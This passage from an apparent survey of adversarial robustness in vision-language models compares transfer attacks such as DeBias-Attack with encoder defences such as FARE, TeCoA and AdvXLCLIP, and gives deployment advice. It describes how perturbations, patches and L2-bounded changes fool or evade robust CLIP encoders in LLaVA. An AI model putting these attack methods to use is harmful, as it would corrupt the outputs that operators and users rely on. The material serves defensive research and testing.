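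Their method, DeBias-Attack, estimates that part and removes most of it. At each step it computes the usual gradient, g, and a reference gradient, b, from a perturbation optimised on the average image with a little noise. If the two point in similar directions, it uses

g − 0.9 · (g · b / ‖b‖²) · b.

For instance, if g = (3, 4) and b = (1, 0), the corrected direction is (0.3, 4). The part shared with the reference shrinks from 3 to 0.3, and the rest is unchanged.

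The next table compares DeBias-Attack with the best earlier attack for each pair of models. It gives attack success rates (%) on the task of finding the text that matches a Flickr30k image, with perturbations limited to 8/255.

| Surrogate | Victim | Best earlier attack | DeBias-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP transformer | ALBEF | 51.8 | 61.5 |
| CLIP transformer | TCL | 50.3 | 65.0 |
| CLIP transformer | Convolutional CLIP | 79.3 | 83.0 |
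| ALBEF | TCL | 96.3 | 97.7 |
| TCL | ALBEF | 98.7 | 93.4 |

The correction helps most when attacks transfer from CLIP to models of a different design. It weakens attacks from TCL to ALBEF, a similar model. The direction it removes may be common to both models, in which case the "surrogate-specific" part belongs to a family of models and is useful for attacks within it. This explanation is uncertain because attacks from ALBEF to TCL do not show the same loss.

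DeBias-Attack also replaces a word in each caption, so these gains do not come only from correcting the image gradient. Perturbations that Yu and colleagues computed for retrieval also lowered the CIDEr score in captioning, where there is no text to alter, from 133.3 to 56.3.

*Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* instead attributes overfitting to an overly narrow search. Its attack tries random mixtures of gradients from earlier steps and keeps those that improve the loss, without estimating which directions are specific to the surrogate.

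## Whether strengthening the encoder protects every task

If an attack works on many tasks because they share an encoder, an encoder that resists the attack should protect all of them. Researchers can test this by replacing the encoder in a model such as LLaVA with a resistant one, leaving the rest unchanged, and repeating the attack on several tasks.

### Training against an attacker

The usual way to strengthen an encoder is adversarial training, which Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, write as a min-max problem:

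min over θ, max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The inner maximisation uses a few steps of projected gradient descent to find a perturbation that raises the current model's loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the model's weights θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The two steps alternate, so each attack targets the latest weights. This often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training, so early defences fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP encoder instead of training a new one.

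The first such defence was TeCoA, which Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. It uses class labels. For an altered image z of category y, the loss is

−log [exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_y))) / Σ_k exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_k)))],

where φ is the image encoder, ψ is the text encoder and t_k is the sentence for category k. The method improved CLIP's accuracy under attack by an average of more than 31 points over ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

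Schlarmann and colleagues identify two weaknesses in this loss. It covers only ImageNet's categories, so training can distort the features that distinguish other things. It also depends only on the direction of the image vector. Doubling the vector's length would leave the loss unchanged, but a language model trained on vectors of the original length might no longer process it correctly.

Their own method, FARE, uses the original encoder's features as the target:

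minimise Σᵢ max ‖φ(z) − φ_org(xᵢ)‖₂² over φ, where the maximum is over all z with ‖z − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε.

FARE's training is close to VEAttack in reverse. An inner attack moves the features away from their clean values, and the encoder is trained to bring them back. FARE needs no labels, captions or task, and because the features stay close to the original ones, the new encoder can be used in LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model. Two passes over ImageNet are enough, which takes about 0.2 per cent of the compute used to train CLIP.

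Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that small changes in the image vector preserve its similarity to any text:

|cos(φ(x), ψ(t)) − cos(φ_org(x), ψ(t))| ≤ 2‖φ(x) − φ_org(x)‖₂ / ‖φ_org(x)‖₂.

If the original vector has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5, each similarity score changes by at most 0.1. This bound applies to zero-shot classification but not to the patch tokens that LLaVA uses, so the effect on LLaVA has to be measured.

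### Results with the same encoder on several tasks

The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B and for CLIP's own zero-shot classification, averaged over 13 datasets. Each cell gives the clean score, then the score under attack at 4/255. The attacks used the correct answers and all the parameters, and both robust encoders were trained at 4/255.

| Encoder | COCO captions | VQAv2 | TextVQA | Classification |
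|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 → 3.1 | 74.5 → 0.0 | 37.1 → 0.0 | 73.1 → 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 88.3 → 35.3 | 63.2 → 31.7 | 20.7 → 9.3 | 54.2 → 31.9 |
| FARE | 102.4 → 40.9 | 68.3 → 30.5 | 27.6 → 10.9 | 61.1 → 32.4 |

FARE protects all four tasks to a similar extent, as the prediction implies, but only partially. The model still loses 60 per cent of its performance on captions, 55 per cent on VQAv2, 61 per cent on TextVQA and 47 per cent on classification.

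The robust encoders do better against attacks that try to force an exact sentence. With the original CLIP, 10,000 optimisation steps at 4/255 made LLaVA produce each of six chosen sentences on all 25 test images. With TeCoA or FARE trained at 4/255, the same attack never succeeded. But Wang, Xie and colleagues found that at 16/255 it succeeded 26.7 per cent of the time with TeCoA and 65.0 per cent with FARE.

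FARE's half-point lead over TeCoA in classification under attack comes almost entirely from PCAM, a medical dataset with two categories. FARE scores 50.2 per cent there, about the same as random guessing, and TeCoA scores 44.0. Without PCAM, both average about 31 per cent.

### The cost on clean images

FARE also lowers scores on unaltered images, much more on some tasks than on others. LLaVA loses 8 per cent of its accuracy on VQAv2 and 11 per cent of its captioning score, but 26 per cent of its accuracy on TextVQA, which requires reading. On EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, CLIP's accuracy falls from 62.6 to 18.3 per cent. LLaVA's F1 score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in the picture, falls from 84.5 to 76.3.

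Training with a smaller perturbation budget reduces this drop in performance on clean images. With FARE trained at 2/255, LLaVA keeps a captioning score of 109.9 and a TextVQA accuracy of 31.9. But under attack at 4/255, its captioning score is 31.0, compared with 40.9 when FARE is trained with the larger budget.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, tried to improve the trade-off by using captions. Their method, DAFT, adds a term to FARE's loss that pulls each altered image towards its own caption and away from the most similar other caption in the batch. They trained all the methods on COCO, which makes it easier to see what each kind of supervision adds. The table gives average scores under attack at 2/255.

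| Training loss | Classification | Captioning | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features only (FARE) | 37.7 | 39.2 | 29.0 |
| Original features and class labels | 26.5 | 26.3 | 25.9 |
| Original features and captions (DAFT) | 38.9 | 41.5 | 30.1 |

Adding class labels weakened the protection on all three tasks, including classification on new datasets. Adding captions helped by only one to two points. DAFT's clean scores were slightly lower than FARE's.

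### Encoders trained against attacks from the start

Much stronger encoders come from adversarial training on web-scale image-text data. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compares several adversarially trained encoders in LLaVA under the same attacks. AdvXLCLIP-L has the same architecture as LLaVA's usual CLIP encoder, and AdvXLCLIP-H is larger. Both learned from images and texts with adversarial perturbations throughout training. AdvXL-G was trained similarly, then adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. ViT-B/16 is a smaller encoder trained adversarially on ImageNet alone.

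The next table gives clean scores and scores under the strongest attack, which had a budget of 8/255.

| Encoder | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions | OK-VQA | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.3 → 1.6 | 79.4 → 0.5 | 56.3 → 0.0 | 42.9 → 0.0 |
| FARE | 108.7 → 17.9 | 66.4 → 8.2 | 52.4 → 8.1 | 31.0 → 5.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.3 → 11.3 | 31.3 → 3.2 | 45.0 → 8.2 | 9.8 → 1.2 |
| AdvXL-G | 108.4 → 45.3 | 63.0 → 23.5 | 52.0 → 25.1 | 22.6 → 9.4 |
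| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 → 53.1 | 71.9 → 30.0 | 53.8 → 26.6 | 39.0 → 16.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 122.7 → 57.2 | 77.4 → 31.3 | 54.9 → 26.9 | 42.3 → 17.8 |

AdvXLCLIP-H nearly matches the original CLIP on clean images. Under attack, its relative drops are between 51 and 60 per cent on all four datasets, compared with 82 to 88 per cent for FARE. The similar drops across captioning and question answering are good evidence that a stronger encoder protects both tasks.

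Malik and colleagues' comparison does not establish their conclusion that training on images and texts together is the critical factor and that scale alone is not enough. ViT-B/16, the encoder trained without text, is also smaller and learned from far less data. Separating the effect of text from that of scale would require adversarially training an encoder on a very large set of images without text.

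Another experiment supports the view that the encoder is the main weak point. When Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder, its average clean captioning score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its scores under the strongest attack were still zero. With the AdvXLCLIP-L encoder, the same training raised the average captioning score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy from 25.9 to 30.2. The training worked best when it updated only the alignment layer and the language model. Updating the encoder as well lowered the captioning score under attack to 35.1.

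Even a strong encoder does not protect every dataset equally. Wang, Xie and colleagues trained ΔCLIP adversarially on about 5.8 billion image-text samples, which took about a week on a large cluster of Google TPUs. At 4/255, its accuracy was 88.0 per cent on a dataset of car models, compared with 12.7 per cent for FARE. On EuroSAT, its accuracy was 5.0 per cent, compared with 11.1 per cent for FARE. ΔCLIP is also larger than FARE and was trained on different data, so adversarial training alone does not explain either gap.

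In image-text retrieval, the attacker can also alter the text, so a stronger image encoder is not enough. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, point out that earlier work left CLIP's text encoder unprotected. They fine-tuned it on adversarial texts and combined it with a robust image encoder. The combination retrieved better under attack than standard CLIP.

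### Protecting a user who fine-tunes the encoder

Many users adapt a public encoder to one classification task. Fully fine-tuning the encoder does not reliably protect them, since AdvEncoder's universal patterns, computed on the public encoder, often still worked on the fine-tuned version.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, first tested simpler defences on a traffic-sign classifier. They tried 19 ways of processing the input, including blurring, noise and JPEG compression. Even with the strongest processing, AdvEncoder succeeded on more than 40 per cent of images. Adversarially training only the final classifier left average success rates above 50 per cent, because the encoder that the attacker had studied stayed the same. Adversarially training the whole network helped more, but reduced accuracy on clean images.

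Their method, Gen-AF, tries to add robustness without losing what the encoder has learned:

1. Train the encoder and classifier on adversarial images, with a much smaller learning rate for the encoder. An extra loss term keeps the distances between altered images similar to those between the clean ones.
2. Slightly change the weights of one layer at a time and measure how much the adversarial loss rises. A small rise means that the layer contributes little to robustness.
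3. Fine-tune only the layers that contribute least, using clean images, and freeze the others.

Models fine-tuned with Gen-AF from ten encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10 classified an average of 78.4 per cent of images correctly under AdvEncoder across six user datasets. Under PAP, another attack on pre-trained encoders, the average was 75.0 per cent, but the lowest single result was 14.2 per cent. Some of the improvement probably comes from better fine-tuning in general, since Gen-AF scored at least 98 per cent with every encoder on traffic signs altered with the 2016 boundary method, while ordinary training reached 92 to 98 per cent on clean signs.

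These attackers computed their patterns on the public encoder, so the results do not show how Gen-AF would perform against an attacker who had the user's own model. The results also cover only classification, since all six tasks are of that kind. Gen-AF protects only the model that one user builds, so other users of the public encoder remain exposed.

### Patches, other norms and natural changes

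Huang and colleagues found that adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders resisted X-Transfer's faint patterns but remained vulnerable to its patches and L2 perturbations. An encoder trained at 4/255 has learned to resist small changes spread across the whole image. A patch can change a few pixels by as much as 255/255, about 64 times that limit. A limit on the perturbation's overall size (its L2 norm) also lets the attacker concentrate the change in a small area.

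Resisting artificial noise also does not guarantee better performance on difficult natural images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested classification, segmentation and question answering under natural adversarial conditions and found that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.

Published scores may also overstate a robust encoder's resistance to faint noise, as the scores in VEAttack did for FARE. Any test of a robust encoder should therefore include strong attacks generated with several surrogate models.

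### Defences that change the input

Adding random noise to each image before the model processes it takes much less computation than retraining. Malik and colleagues found that this raised ordinary LLaVA's scores under attack from near zero to levels comparable with those of robust models, with little loss on clean images. The noise raised the average cosine similarity between the features of adversarial images and those of their clean originals from 0.53 to 0.71. With AdvXLCLIP-L and adversarial instruction tuning, the similarity was already about 0.95, so there was less for the noise to correct.

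An attacker who knows about the noise can optimise the perturbation over many noisy copies of the image. The noise still helped against this attack, but Malik and colleagues state that the benefit does not extend to attackers with full knowledge who adapt to the defence. They therefore recommend noise only where the attacker does not know exactly how the system processes its input. Warning the language model in ordinary LLaVA that the image might be adversarial helped very little.

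### Choosing a defence for a public encoder

For a model that uses the original CLIP encoder and cannot be retrained, FARE is the simplest replacement. The operator should first check clean performance on the actual task, especially if it involves reading text or unusual kinds of image. An operator who can retrain the alignment layer and adapt the language model would do better with AdvXLCLIP-L, which gives more protection and reduces performance on clean images less. Most of this evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5, so a newer model with a different encoder should be tested separately.

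Those tests should cover every task the system performs and include patches and larger perturbation budgets. If the system processes its inputs, the test attack has to account for that. Keeping secret which public robust encoder the system uses offers limited protection, since perturbations computed on robust encoders often transfer well to other models.

Even with AdvXLCLIP-H, LLaVA lost more than half its score on each of the four datasets at 8/255. The operator therefore needs another check on the output when a wrong answer would have serious consequences. A second model with the same encoder would be a poor choice, because the same altered image could cause errors in both.
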